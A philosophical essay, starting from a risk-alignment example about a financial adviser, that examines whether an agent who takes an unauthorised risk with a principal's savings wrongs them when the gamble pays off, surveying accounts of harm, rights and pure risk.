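# Taking Risks a Principal Would Reject: Is the Principal Wronged If It Turns Out Well?

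## A risky investment that paid off, and what it means to wrong someone

People often make risky decisions for others. An adviser invests a client's savings, or a relative picks a treatment for a patient too ill to choose. The person who acts is the *agent*, and the person they act for is the *principal*. Agents sometimes take risks that their principals would have refused, and some of those risks leave the principal with more than their own choice would have. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the agent has then wronged the principal, and those who think so disagree about what the wrong is. The dispute also draws on the law of trustees and other agents, and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain.

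### The saver's case

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) is about software that acts for its users, but one of its examples involves an ordinary financial adviser. A fairly cautious person who values money learns that the adviser made an extremely risky bet with their retirement savings and could have lost everything. The bet paid off, and the saver has slightly more than a safer investment would have produced. Clatterbuck and her co-authors ask, "Have you been deprived of anything you value?" Their answer depends on whether the saver values caution for itself or only as a means to money. They add in a footnote that whether the adviser wronged the saver is a broader question, which might also involve things like informed consent.

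The wider question is easier to discuss with invented numbers. The saver has $500,000. The safe plan is certain to turn it into $600,000. The bet has a 90 percent chance of turning it into $700,000 and a 10 percent chance of turning it into $100,000, for an average of $640,000, or $40,000 more than the safe plan. The adviser takes the bet without telling the saver, and it yields $700,000.

Much depends on what the adviser knew about the saver's attitude to risk. In the forbidden bet, the saver had told the adviser never to make bets of this kind. In the case of known caution, the saver gave no instruction, but the adviser knew from long acquaintance how cautious the saver was. In the case of unknown attitude, the adviser made the bet without knowing how the saver felt about risk.

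### What an attitude to risk is

The risk in the saver's case is the one-in-ten chance of retiring on $100,000. An *attitude to risk* is the weight a person gives to the worse and better possible results of a choice, beyond how likely and how good each result is. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre old one. Each thinks they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and is certain of getting one at the old. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate chooses the old one. They agree about the food and the odds, so they must differ in how much weight they give to possibly missing out on a table relative to possibly having a better dinner.

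Many people refuse bets with money only because the dollars that pay the rent matter more to them than the dollars that pay for a cruise. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) gives a medical example that avoids this complication. A patient must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years and one that has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by eighteen. Every year is equally good to the patient. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, which is less than two, yet plenty of people would give up the two years to avoid the chance of losing eighteen. Some decision theorists think this is irrational, but Thoma reports that a growing number think people can rationally be more or less cautious. The saver is best understood in the same way, in that each dollar is worth as much to them as the next, and they would still have taken the safe plan.

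Such savers are common. In experiments that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

### Harm, fault and blame

Someone who hears about the bet may say that the adviser acted wrongly, is to blame, harmed the saver, or wronged the saver. These are four separate judgments, though people conflate them in conversation. In this case, some may well be true and others false.

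The bet did not harm the saver in the usual sense, which is to make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Without the bet the saver would have had $600,000, and with it they have $700,000. (Had the bet failed, they would have been $500,000 worse off than under the safe plan.) Some philosophers define harm more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Seana Shiffrin's example of a gold bar that drops from the sky as a gift and hits its new owner on the head. According to Shiffrin, the blow harms the owner even though the gold more than makes up for it. But the saver suffered no such injury, or even any worry, because they heard about the bet only after it had paid off.

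People who act wrongly without knowing what they are doing are not always to blame. Miller (2019), in *Ignorance and Blame*, imagines a host who puts arsenic in a guest's tea, thinking it is sugar. The host is blameless if somebody has secretly replaced the sugar with arsenic, but is to blame if the host keeps both on one shelf in unlabeled jars. The adviser who did not know the saver's attitude to risk could be in either position. If a colleague had filed a bolder client's questionnaire under the saver's name, the bet would still be a mistake, but hardly the adviser's fault. An adviser who never asked is more like the host with the unlabeled jars.

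Blaming someone is also different from judging that they deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes a criminal who recognizes that a partner's crime was wrong but feels only admiration for how well the partner carried it out. A saver with an unexpected $100,000 might feel much the same about the adviser. So the saver's good mood is poor evidence that the adviser did nothing blameworthy and, for similar reasons, poor evidence about whether the adviser wronged the saver.

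### Wronging someone

Acting wrongly involves only the person who acts, while wronging also involves the person who is wronged. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, explains the difference by what the wronged person can demand, which is usually an explanation, an apology or compensation. Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, distinguishes the point of view of the person acting, which concerns how well or badly they behaved in light of their reasons and excuses, from that of the person affected, which concerns whether the action wronged them and how seriously.

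An adviser could do badly on Frick's first question without wronging the saver. If the firm forbids its staff to place large orders on Fridays and the adviser places one, the adviser breaches a duty to the firm, but the saver has no particular grievance. It may also be possible to wrong someone without being at fault. Slavny mentions the view that breaking a promise is a wrong even if the promisor couldn't help it. On that view, if an adviser promises to keep the saver's money in bonds and a computer failure sends the order astray, the adviser has wronged the saver but done nothing blameworthy.

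For the saver, it matters more whether someone can be wronged without being harmed. A 1986 example from James Woodward, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that this is possible. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline seat because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved Smith's life but violated Smith's right against racial discrimination. According to Woodward, this is because discrimination is unfair and stigmatizes people regardless of how it affects their other interests.

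This is persuasive about Smith, but it is less clear how far it applies to the saver. Smith was insulted at the ticket counter, and nothing that later happened to the plane could undo that. The most obvious harm the saver risked was losing money, which didn't happen. Anyone who thinks the adviser wronged the saver in the same way the ticket agent wronged Smith has to identify something in the saver's case that the $700,000 doesn't change.

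### Duties owed to a person

Philosophers explain wronging through *directed duties*, which are duties one person owes to another. Jonker's *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (2020) starts from a promise to help a friend, Stephanie, move house. The promisor ought to help and also owes it to Stephanie to help, so failing to turn up wrongs her. A person can also wrong someone without a promise or prior relationship, for example by burning down a stranger's house. By contrast, a duty not to cut down redwoods for fun, if it rests on the value of the trees, is owed to nobody in particular.

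A duty is not more binding because it is owed to someone. Jonker observes that any duty, including the duty about redwoods, tends to exclude certain considerations instead of merely outweighing them. Jonker is also unconvinced by the proposal that the person to whom a duty is owed has a special standing to demand its performance, because outsiders may demand it too, and sometimes should, as when the victim is too timid to speak up or does not know what is going on. The saver was in that position, and a colleague who noticed the bet while it was still open could have insisted that the adviser get out of it.

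Jonker's own proposal is that, after a breach, the person wronged is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and the one who can accept the apology and forgive. Others may criticize, report or refuse to do business with the adviser, but they can't forgive the adviser on the saver's behalf.

In practice, the saver has no financial loss to compensate, but the adviser may still owe an apology. Jonker understands the practice of repair as resting on the thought that someone who breaches a directed duty not only sets back the other person's interests but also fails to show that they mean to act with proper regard for them. That failure could remain even when the result is good. But the idea of a directed duty leaves open which duties an adviser has. In the forbidden bet, an obvious candidate is a duty to follow the saver's instruction. In the case of known caution, the duty would have to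 rest on what the adviser knew about the saver, and in the case of unknown attitude, perhaps on a duty to find out. Most of the disagreement is about whether such duties exist and what they require.

### When there is a good reason for the breach

An agent can have a sufficient reason for failing to do what they owe someone. Thomson (1977), in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, introduced terms for this that many philosophers still use. An agent *infringes* a right by bringing about what the other person has a right against, and *violates* it if doing so is wrong. In her example, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the porch of an owner who is out of town. Rescuers who break open the box infringe the owner's rights but do not violate them, because they do not act wrongly given what is at stake.

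Thomson rejects two other descriptions of the rescue. The first is that the rescuers act wrongly but have an excuse. Excuses suggest something like rage or panic, but the rescuers may be perfectly calm. It would also be false to tell them that they ought not to go ahead. The second is that the owner never had a right that covered emergencies like this one. Thomson replies that the rescuers must afterward offer to pay at least some of the cost of the box and the drug, and asks why they would have to if the owner had no right in the matter.

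Thomson then changes the story so that the rescuers reach the owner by telephone and the owner says no. Going ahead now looks more suspect. She remarks that people who would approve of the original rescue but not this one must be assuming that the absent owner would quite likely have agreed. If the rescuers knew the owner would refuse, the lack of a call would not improve their position. This suggests that an adviser who knows the saver is cautious and would say no is not much better placed than one who has heard the saver say it.

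The adviser also has a far weaker case than the rescuers. No life depended on the bet. It offered an average gain of $40,000, but the gain would go to the saver, who did not want it on those terms. Thomson agrees with Robert Nozick that the prospect of more good in the world does not by itself justify an action, because the action may violate a right. In one of her examples, a man with a headache owns an aspirin and does not wish to take it. Making him take it might do more good than leaving him alone, but it might still violate his right. The adviser could claim a justification like the rescuers' if the bank that held the safe plan were about to fail, the saver could not be reached, and the bet were the only way to move the money in time.

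Philosophers disagree about whether a justified breach still wrongs anyone. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a wrong simply is an infringement of a right, which implies that the rescuers wrong the owner of the drug. Frick doubts this, and uses Joel Feinberg's case of a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker infringes the owner's property rights and owes compensation, but Frick thinks it sounds off to say that the hiker *wronged* the owner, because wronging someone involves damage to the relationship between the two people. That seems right about the cabin, since a reasonable owner would want the money for the furniture but bear no grudge. The saver, however, might be pleased with the money and still decide never to trust the adviser again.

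The absence of any loss does not show that the adviser infringed no right. Thomson infers that a right was infringed from the fact that compensation is owed. We cannot infer that no right was infringed from the fact that nothing is owed, because a duty to cover costs requires no payment when there are no costs. The link between infringement and compensation is also contested. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* contains two arguments against the thesis that infringing a right always creates a duty to compensate for its costs. And Schauer points out in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* that under American law, people whose property rights are overridden for good reason routinely receive compensation, while people whose rights to free speech or due process give way to a strong public interest typically get nothing, even though they had those rights.

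### Six answers

On the simplest view, the saver has no complaint because they ended up better off. On a second view, the adviser wronged the saver by exposing them to a risk they had not accepted. Others hold that an agent must choose by the principal's attitude to risk, so the adviser did wrong by substituting a bolder one. A familiar legal answer is that an agent who exceeds the authority the principal has given commits a wrong whatever the result. Some philosophers think the saver's approval can remove the wrong, whether the saver gives it afterward or would have given it if asked. Defenders of paternalism, which means overriding a person's will without their consent for their own good, may hold that the saver's good was reason enough for the adviser to go against the saver's wishes.

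## The view that a principal who ends up better off has not been wronged

The simplest answer to the saver's case is that the saver has $700,000 instead of $600,000 and so has nothing to complain about. The argument for this answer starts from widely held ideas about rights and harm, though the answer sounds dismissive when stated so briefly.

### The argument

The argument has three premises: an agent wrongs a person only by breaching one of that person's rights, rights protect their holders' interests, and the bet did not set back the saver's interests. If all three are true, the adviser breached none of the saver's rights and so did not wrong the saver.

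Bowen (2022) observes in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* that many philosophers accept the first premise. Frick's hiker infringes the cabin owner's rights without wronging the owner. This case is not a counterexample, because the premise only rules out wronging someone whose rights have not been infringed.

The second premise comes from the *interest theory* of rights, which Bowen calls the dominant theory of what rights are. In its standard form, X has a right against Y that Y do something only if, and because, X's wellbeing is weighty enough to put Y under a duty to do it. The "because" means that the duty exists for X's sake, which explains why Y owes it to X in particular and why breaching it wrongs X, rather than merely being wrong.

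The third premise relies on the usual sense of harm, which philosophers call the *counterfactual account*: Y harms X if and only if Y makes X worse off than X would have been if Y had not acted that way. The bet did no harm in this sense, since it left the saver $100,000 better off than they would have been without it. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) describes this account as the more traditional one and defends a rival, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. The bet did no harm on that account either, since the saver had $500,000 before it and $700,000 after it.

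On the interest theory, the saver has a right that the adviser not place the bet only if the saver's wellbeing was weighty enough to require the adviser to hold back. Holding back would have cost the saver $100,000, and a duty that makes the saver poorer can hardly exist for the sake of the saver's wellbeing. Bowen also reports that on most theories, other things being equal, a right is as strong as the harm its violation would do to its holder. By that measure, a right against the winning bet would have no strength.

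The evidence available to the adviser also favored the bet, at least if the saver's interests are purely financial, because the bet's average result was better than the safe plan's. The bet was against the saver's interests only if those interests include their caution as well as their money. This matters because some philosophers tie rights to the evidence available to the person acting, and it may seem unfair to use a result the adviser couldn't have known. The saver's case is therefore harder for critics of the adviser than one in which somebody plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate, who stands to gain nothing.

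### Whether the risk was a wrong of its own

Critics can reply that the adviser wronged the saver on the day of the bet by exposing them to a one-in-ten chance of retiring on $100,000. Defenders of the simple view might appeal to the law. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that people who sue for negligence must prove actual damage. Exposure to a risk alone gives them no claim, however foreseeable and unreasonable the risk was. Adar and Perry want to challenge this requirement, but they describe it as one of the most fundamental in negligence law.

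The legal theorist Heidi Hurd, in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), thinks the requirement reflects a moral truth, "No harm, no foul." She asks whether walking under a heavy safe hung above the street makes your life go any worse if the safe doesn't fall and you never learn it was there. She concludes that freedom from an unknown risk that comes to nothing is not a good at all. The saver was in much the same position while the bet was open, going to work, paying their bills and sleeping as well as usual.

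Hurd also doubts that risks exist independently of what people know. If physical laws determine how events turn out, at least for things as large as safes and bullets, then whatever did not happen was never going to happen. The 10 percent chance of disaster reflected only the adviser's ignorance, and it is hard to see how that ignorance could injure the saver. This argument seems to prove less than Hurd wants. She accepts that there are objective statistics, such as how often it rains under a certain type of cloud. If bets like this one fail one time in ten, that frequency might support a duty not to make them with someone else's savings. Hurd objects that there is no principled way to sort risks into types, but she is criticizing a theory that requires judges to compare everything two neighbors risk doing to each other, from dog bites to floods, and judging a single bet doesn't require that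 comparison.

In an earlier article, *The Deontology of Negligence* (1996), Hurd charged that it is circular to treat a risk of wrong as a wrong. A risk is always a risk of something. If the adviser risked wronging the saver, and that wrong consists in taking a risk, then the adviser only risked taking a risk, and we still haven't said what the risk was of. So the wrong must be something else, such as losing the saver's money. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, quotes this charge and replies that a risky act may be one kind of harm and threaten another. This isn't circular as long as the two kinds differ, and the same goes for wrongs. Placani is right about this, as I think most readers will agree, because threats work the same way. A threat is always a threat to do something else, but both making it and carrying it out can be wrong. Hurd's argument does show that exposing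 people to risk can't be the only kind of wrong, but critics of the adviser needn't claim that it is.

Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, supplies a better argument, although she does not share the simple view. She argues that imposing a risk and imposing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the result. Suppose someone points a loaded gun at your head and tries to fire it. Fried thinks most people would say that the central wrong is that the gunman could have killed you, just as the central wrong in a murder is the killing. Some philosophers instead locate the wrong in the contempt this expresses, and others in the fear it causes. If the view Fried attributes to most people is right, risky conduct is bad because of the harm it may bring. Defenders of the simple view can add that when the harm never comes, the saver has nothing to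 complain about.

Fried would reject that last step. She finds it perplexing that so many theorists refuse to condemn conduct until they know how it turned out, since people have to decide what to do before they know the consequences. Hurd and Moore (2002) answer in *Negligence in the Air* that a duty not to cause losses can guide an adviser as well as a duty not to risk them, because an adviser who wants to comply with either must work out how likely a loss is.

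Fried is more persuasive about the law. People who sue for negligence usually want compensation, and without a loss there is nothing to compensate. But the state punishes drunk drivers even when they hit nobody. So negligence law may require damage because of the remedy people are seeking, in which case the requirement is very little evidence about whether anyone has wronged them.

Stephen Perry (who is not Adar's co-author) holds that a risk of harm is not itself a harm. According to Placani and Fried, Perry (2003) argues in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* that people have core interests, such as not being injured, and further interests that derive from these, such as not being put at risk of injury by others. He counts only a setback to a core interest as a harm. Placani objects that Perry simply assumes that risks do not set back core interests, but the assumption looks reasonable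 for the saver, whose savings grew.

Perry's position is less useful to defenders than it first appears, because he thinks a derived interest can support a right. In his example, I can have a right that you not try to injure me, even if your attempt fails and does me no harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) likewise denies that a risk can interfere with its victim's interests, but allows that it may still be wrongful. Both positions support the premise that the bet did not harm the saver, but they also allow that the adviser may have wronged the saver. Defenders also need the claim that a derived interest never supports a right when the core interest behind it is unharmed, which neither position provides.

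### Blame without a victim

Defenders of this view need not approve of the adviser. Hurd distinguishes culpability, which is about the person who acts, from wrongdoing, which is about the act. She admits that this gives "wrongdoing" a narrower meaning than in ordinary English. Hurd and Moore say that people who take unreasonable risks deserve blame for being culpable, but not for violating anyone's rights.

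The blame can be serious. Lawyers call people reckless if they knowingly take an unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they take an unreasonable risk without noticing it. The adviser looks reckless in the forbidden bet and in the case of known caution, and perhaps only negligent in the case of unknown attitude. The firm could dismiss the adviser for either. The saver would be sensible to move their money, since an adviser who makes separate bets like this for ten clients can expect to leave one of them with $100,000. But on this view the saver can't demand an apology as the injured party, or forgive the adviser, because the saver wasn't injured.

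This view is more reasonable than it may sound. If someone drives drunk through a village at night and hits nothing, the villagers may want the driver off the road without each having a personal grievance.

However, defenders need to explain what made the adviser reckless. The bet had a higher expected return than the safe plan. If that is enough to make it suit the saver's interests, it is hard to see why the risk was unjustifiable. If the risk was unjustifiable because the adviser knew the saver was cautious, the fault lay in how the adviser treated the saver, and it is odd to insist that the adviser owed the saver nothing better. If defenders appeal instead to professional standards that forbid staking anyone's retirement on a single bet, the adviser would deserve the same blame for making the bet for a client who enjoys gambling.

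### The passenger who missed the crash

Woodward's ticket agent saved Smith's life by refusing to sell him a seat. That case is already a problem for the simple view, but defenders could treat racial discrimination as a special kind of wrong. Bowen's *Plane Crash* makes that reply harder to give. An attendant takes a dislike to a passenger and refuses to let her board, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on it. The refusal left the passenger far better off, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm her. Yet Bowen thinks it violated her rights. She would feel wronged, as well as thinking that the attendant had acted wrongly.

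Defenders can still say that the attendant was spiteful and should lose the job but did not wrong the passenger, though few people will believe this. Defenders might instead revise the interest theory so that rights depend on how people fare in normal circumstances. Planes normally land safely, so refusing to let someone board normally leaves them worse off, and the passenger has her right after all. This revision would suit defenders well, because a bet with a 90 percent chance of success normally leaves the saver richer.

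Bowen rejects the revision because of another case. A hitman shoots a victim. A second hitman, who follows the first on every job, would have killed the victim at once if the first had failed. In this pair's normal circumstances, the victim dies either way, so the revised theory implies that the victim had no right against the first hitman. Bowen gives a more realistic example of factories that always spring up near one another, where each causes harm that its neighbor would have caused anyway. Bowen proposes asking instead whether an action could easily have left the person worse off, a test that would count against the adviser as well as the attendant.

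The passenger's case still differs from the saver's. The attendant kept the passenger off a flight she was about to board, and she ended up better off because of an unrelated accident, whereas the saver's gain came from the bet itself. Defenders may therefore say that only the passenger lost anything, when she was stopped at the gate.

### Harmed in one respect

On this reply, the passenger was better off overall but worse off in one respect, because being turned away inconvenienced her. If a single aspect of someone's wellbeing can support a right, the interest theory can allow that the attendant wronged her. Bowen objects that this does not cover the case of the hitmen, since the first hitman's shot left the victim no worse off in any respect than the second's would have. That is a good reason to doubt the reply as a general theory of rights, but the reply might still apply to the saver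 if the bet harmed them in some respect.

One possible harm to the saver is the shock of finding out. Hurd and Moore accept that a risk is a kind of harm when its victim knows about it, because fear interferes with people's lives. The saver, though, learned about the bet only after the danger had passed. They might still lie awake thinking about the $100,000, which would be a small but real harm. But that distress is a strange basis for a complaint about the bet, because it implies that an adviser who kept the bet secret would have treated the saver better than one who confessed. Fried similarly points out that attempted murder is wrong even if the intended victim never hears of it.

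The saver may also have lost their trust in the adviser. Finding a new adviser takes time and money, although the saver has learned something useful about the old one. It is easy to argue in a circle about this loss, and Bowen warns against counting interests that people have only because of what others owe them. If the saver stopped trusting the adviser because the adviser had wronged them, the loss of trust can't be what made the bet a wrong. If they stopped because the adviser turned out to be reckless, defenders of the view can explain that without saying the saver was wronged.

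The saver was also exposed to the risk for months. If they had needed the money while the bet was going badly, they might have suffered an ordinary loss, but nothing like that happened. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the unpopular view that exposure to an unwanted risk can itself be a harm. The fact that people pay for safety gives this view some support. Suppose an agent secretly lets a client's fire insurance lapse for a year, there is no fire, and the agent hands over the unspent premium. The client is richer, but probably furious. On the other hand, nobody would buy insurance against a fire they knew wasn't coming. Bowen, who thinks pure risks can violate rights, admits that he would pay little or nothing to avoid a danger he knew would never happen.

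A better candidate comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose example Placani uses. Someone breaks a promise, and the person they made it to happens to end up better off. Feinberg thinks that person has still suffered a kind of harm, because they have an interest in being able to determine their own future. In the forbidden bet, the saver had decided that their retirement would not depend on a gamble, and for months it did. This would set back that interest even if the saver never found out. The saver also seems to have this interest apart from anything the adviser owes them, since people benefit from being able to settle things and plan around them.

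Defenders of this view can reply that people want control over their savings because their finances usually go better that way, and that this time the saver did better without it. That is plausible for a saver who only wanted a comfortable retirement, but less so for one who gave the instruction to settle the matter. In the case where the saver's attitude to risk is unknown, the saver had given no instruction, so it is much harder to say which of their decisions the bet overrode.

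## The view that an unaccepted risk is itself a wrong

A woman is asleep in her room. Her housemate comes in, puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at the woman's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The housemate never does this again, and the woman never finds out. This is a *pure risk*, a risk of harm that never turns into harm, and versions of the case appear in much of the philosophical writing on the ethics of risk.

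Most of them think the housemate wronged her. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith points out that no amount of enjoyment could justify the game, that anyone could use force to stop it, and that the housemate would deserve punishment. We would expect all of this if the housemate had breached one of her rights. If so, people can wrong someone by exposing them to a risk that causes no harm, and the adviser may have wronged the saver on the day of the bet. But the bet differs from the game in several ways, so whether the same reasoning applies to it depends on what makes the game a wrong.

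### Three ways a risk might be a harm

The most direct answer is that being at risk is bad for people. Bowen (2022) rejects this answer in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* but explains its appeal. Many theories about when the state may use force, or how strong a right is, already rely on harm. If risks are harms, those theories cover roulette without additions.

According to Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Claire Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that someone whose preference to avoid a risk is frustrated is worse off for it. On this view, if someone points a gun at a sleeping woman who would have preferred not to be put at risk, her life goes worse in that respect, even if she sleeps through it.

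John Oberdiek objects that uninformed preferences are a poor guide to what is good for people. A fully informed sleeper would know that the gun wasn't going to fire, and wouldn't mind. Bowen replies on Finkelstein's behalf that people can be well informed before an event without knowing how it will turn out. Someone with a cherry allergy that flares up half the time can know this and decline cherry pie.

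Bowen's own objection is harder to answer. A man wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow has done him no good. Bowen thinks that people who want to avoid a risk of harm nearly always want this only as a means of avoiding the harm, so when the harm never comes, the frustrated desire does them no harm. He allows that some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake. But then the risk would harm only those people, and the housemate's game is surely objectionable whether or not the sleeper is one of them.

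Placani thinks some risks are harmful because of how the person imposing them treats the victim. Someone who acts in order to harm you makes you a target and denies your equal standing, and this sets back your interest in dignity even if the harm never comes. In one of her examples, a daughter aims at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, but a passing car blocks the view. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off.

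Placani's argument covers only risks that people impose without consent and with the aim of doing harm. She sets aside the case of a man who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting, and who would be devastated if anyone got hurt. The housemate, who plays for the thrill, looks more like him than like the daughter, so the argument doesn't obviously cover the standard roulette case. Placani thinks that reckless and negligent risks can also offend against dignity, but she doesn't try to determine which ones do. Bowen adds that Placani has the explanation backwards, because pointing a gun at people is disrespectful in virtue of their right that you not do it, and so the disrespect can't be the source of that right.

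Oberdiek argues instead that risks reduce people's autonomy. To run your own life you need a range of worthwhile options, and a risk can take some of them away without your noticing. If someone lays a trap on a path, you can no longer walk there safely, whether or not you ever try. Likewise, if a bullet passes just to the left of your head, stepping left at that moment would have killed you.

It is odd to describe attempted murder as taking away the victim's option to step left. Placani observes that the victim would complain that somebody tried to kill them, and would hardly mention the lost option. She also imagines someone firing at a person in a coma, who had no such option to lose. Bowen makes a similar point about the sleeper and babies.

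### Risks that exist only in the evidence

Rowe's objection applies to all three accounts. In Rowe's example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is enjoying the weather on a park bench. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. By her evidence Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying, but he is in no danger. Rowe argues that this risk exists only in Beth's mind, and that nothing that exists only in her mind can set back Adam's interests.

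Some risks seem to exist independently of what anyone knows. In Rowe's example, Beth switches on a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that will shoot Adam if number 13 comes up. It doesn't come up. If the risk harmed Adam, it must have done so while the balls were tumbling, because there was no risk before Beth switched the machine on and none once a ball had dropped. But someone looking after Adam's interests who had a perfect prediction that 13 wouldn't come up would pay nothing to stop the machine. We can reply that nobody has such predictions, but then we are again talking about what people know.

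The view also has a second difficulty, which arises when the harm occurs. Bowen imagines two people who receive identical electric shocks, one after a 50 percent risk and the other after a 25 percent risk. Suppose the shock is a harm of 100 and a risk is a harm in proportion to its probability. The first person has then suffered 150 and the second 125, though their injuries are the same. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both have suffered 100. But without the shock, the first person would have suffered 50 and the second 25. The same shock therefore makes the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75, which is no more believable than the original result.

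These arguments make it hard to maintain that a pure risk is a harm. But Rowe still thinks Beth wronged Adam, and Bowen still thinks the housemate violated the sleeper's rights.

### The shot that could easily have killed her

Bowen instead proposes changing what rights protect. He begins with the interest theory, on which people's rights exist for the sake of their wellbeing, and adds what he calls the Safety Condition. Under this condition, X has a right that Y do something only if, and because, Y's failure to do it causes X to be worse off than X would have been in at least one close world, and the difference in wellbeing is weighty enough to give Y a duty to do it. A close world is a way things could easily have gone.

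Bowen borrows an illustration from Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breeze would have moved the second. The sleeper was like the ball on the cone. To apply the condition, we compare how she fares in all the close worlds where the housemate plays with how she fares in all the close worlds where the housemate doesn't. In one of the worlds where the housemate plays, the bullet is under the firing pin and she dies. That satisfies the condition, even though she was not actually harmed. The same test explains why Bowen's airline passenger had a right to board the plane that crashed, since it could easily have landed safely.

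Bowen's view is attractive because it avoids the implication that the housemate respected the sleeper's rights by sheer luck, which would follow if rights depended only on results. It also avoids the puzzle about the two electric shocks, because it doesn't count the risk as a harm. The blank cartridge case is more awkward for Bowen. His condition depends on the facts, so it matters whether Beth could easily have picked up a live round. If every cartridge in the house was a blank, she put Adam in no danger in any close world, and it is hard to see what right she violated. Some philosophers avoid this result by making rights depend on the evidence instead.

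### Wrong because killing is wrong

The natural explanation of why the housemate shouldn't have played is that she might have killed someone. This is simpler than the accounts above, and none of them quite captures it. In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) develop it into a theory. They observe that if an act is wrong, it is sometimes also wrong to risk it, whatever makes the act wrong. So we should expect the wrongness of the risk to come from the wrongness of the thing risked, and we don't need to find some separate damage that risks do. On their Buck-Passing Account, it is wrong to risk an act because doing so makes it more probable that the facts that would make the act wrong will obtain.

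In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) agrees with the general idea but has two objections to this version. First, if the killer's intention is part of what makes a killing wrong, then on the Buck-Passing Account roulette is wrong because it makes an intention to kill more likely. But someone who plays for fun doesn't become more likely to intend a death, and someone who plays in the hope of killing already intends one. Second, raising the probability of killing someone is just what it means to risk killing them, so the account comes close to the claim that risking is wrong because it is risking.

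On Maheshwari's Simple Account, it is wrong to risk killing because killing is wrong. The puzzle is how the wrongness of killing the sleeper can explain why risking her life was wrong, since nobody killed her. Maheshwari answers that "killing is wrong" is a general moral truth that holds whether or not anybody dies. She compares risking with trying. Someone who points a loaded gun has begun something that could become a killing, and we can criticize them for it before we know how it ends. She also applies the account to a player who doesn't know his gun is a fake. The comparison with trying is more strained there, because a fake gun couldn't have killed anyone, but most people would agree that he did wrong.

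Parr and Slavny, like Maheshwari, mainly explain why pure risks are *wrong*. Showing that the housemate *wronged the sleeper* takes a further step, but an easy one in this case. Killing her would have wronged her in particular, so if that is why the risk was wrong, she is the obvious person for the housemate to have wronged.

### A gamble that favored the person exposed

Neither the sleeper nor the man on the bench had anything to gain. When these philosophers discuss risks that do some good, such as driving, the benefit often goes to someone other than the person at risk. In the saver's case, the same person would receive the likely gain of $100,000 or bear the possible loss of $500,000, both measured against the safe plan, and the bet was a good one for them on average. An explanation that works for roulette may therefore not apply to the saver.

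Finkelstein's account mostly fits the saver's case. The saver would have preferred the safe plan in every version of the case, even the one in which the adviser didn't know this, so the adviser frustrated a preference each time. A client who loved gambling would have no such complaint, which seems right. Bowen's point about the skier is still a problem for the account. If the saver wanted to avoid the risk only to keep the money, and they kept it, the frustrated preference did them no harm.

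The dignity account explains less well why the saver is wronged, because the adviser was trying to make the saver richer, not targeting them. There is still something disrespectful about the forbidden bet, but the disrespect seems to come from ignoring the client's instructions rather than from the risk. If a bold client ordered the bet and a disapproving adviser quietly put the money in the safe plan, that client could complain of much the same disrespect, though the adviser exposed them to less risk than they had asked for.

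Surprisingly, Oberdiek's account fits the saver better than it fits the sleeper. The saver was awake, and for months may have been making decisions that depended on the money. If they had given notice at work because they were counting on $600,000, that would have been safe under the safe plan. While the bet was open, it had a one-in-ten chance of being a terrible mistake, and they had no way of knowing this. The bet was much like a trap on a path. However, a bold client who knew nothing of the bet would have the same complaint, so the complaint has little to do with caution. It is also weaker if the saver had no decisions to make before the bet paid off, and the extra $100,000 gave them new options.

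On Bowen's account, the saver could easily have ended up with $100,000, and a loss of $500,000 is surely large enough to matter. But the same test also works in reverse. If the adviser had kept to the safe plan, the saver would have been $100,000 worse off than in the close worlds where the adviser bets and wins. So the test also allows for a right that the adviser *place* the bet, and the saver can hardly have both rights.

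Bowen recognizes that his condition could let in too many rights, and he stresses that it is necessary for a right but not sufficient. His most similar case to the saver's is an unconscious patient with a burst aneurysm, who will die without a serious operation. It would take only a small miracle for the bleeding to stop by itself, so a world in which it does might count as close, and the operation leaves the patient worse off than in that world. Bowen excludes this world because the laws of nature rule it out, but they don't rule out losing bets. He also suggests that it may be easier to have a right against someone's doing harm than against their allowing it. This favors a right against the bet, because an adviser who places a losing bet does harm, while one who never bets only allows the saver to miss a possible gain. But it would equally favor leaving everyone's savings in cash. The account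 lacks a way to weigh the chance of losing $500,000 against the much higher chance of gaining $100,000. Closeness doesn't settle this, because winning and losing were both close possibilities.

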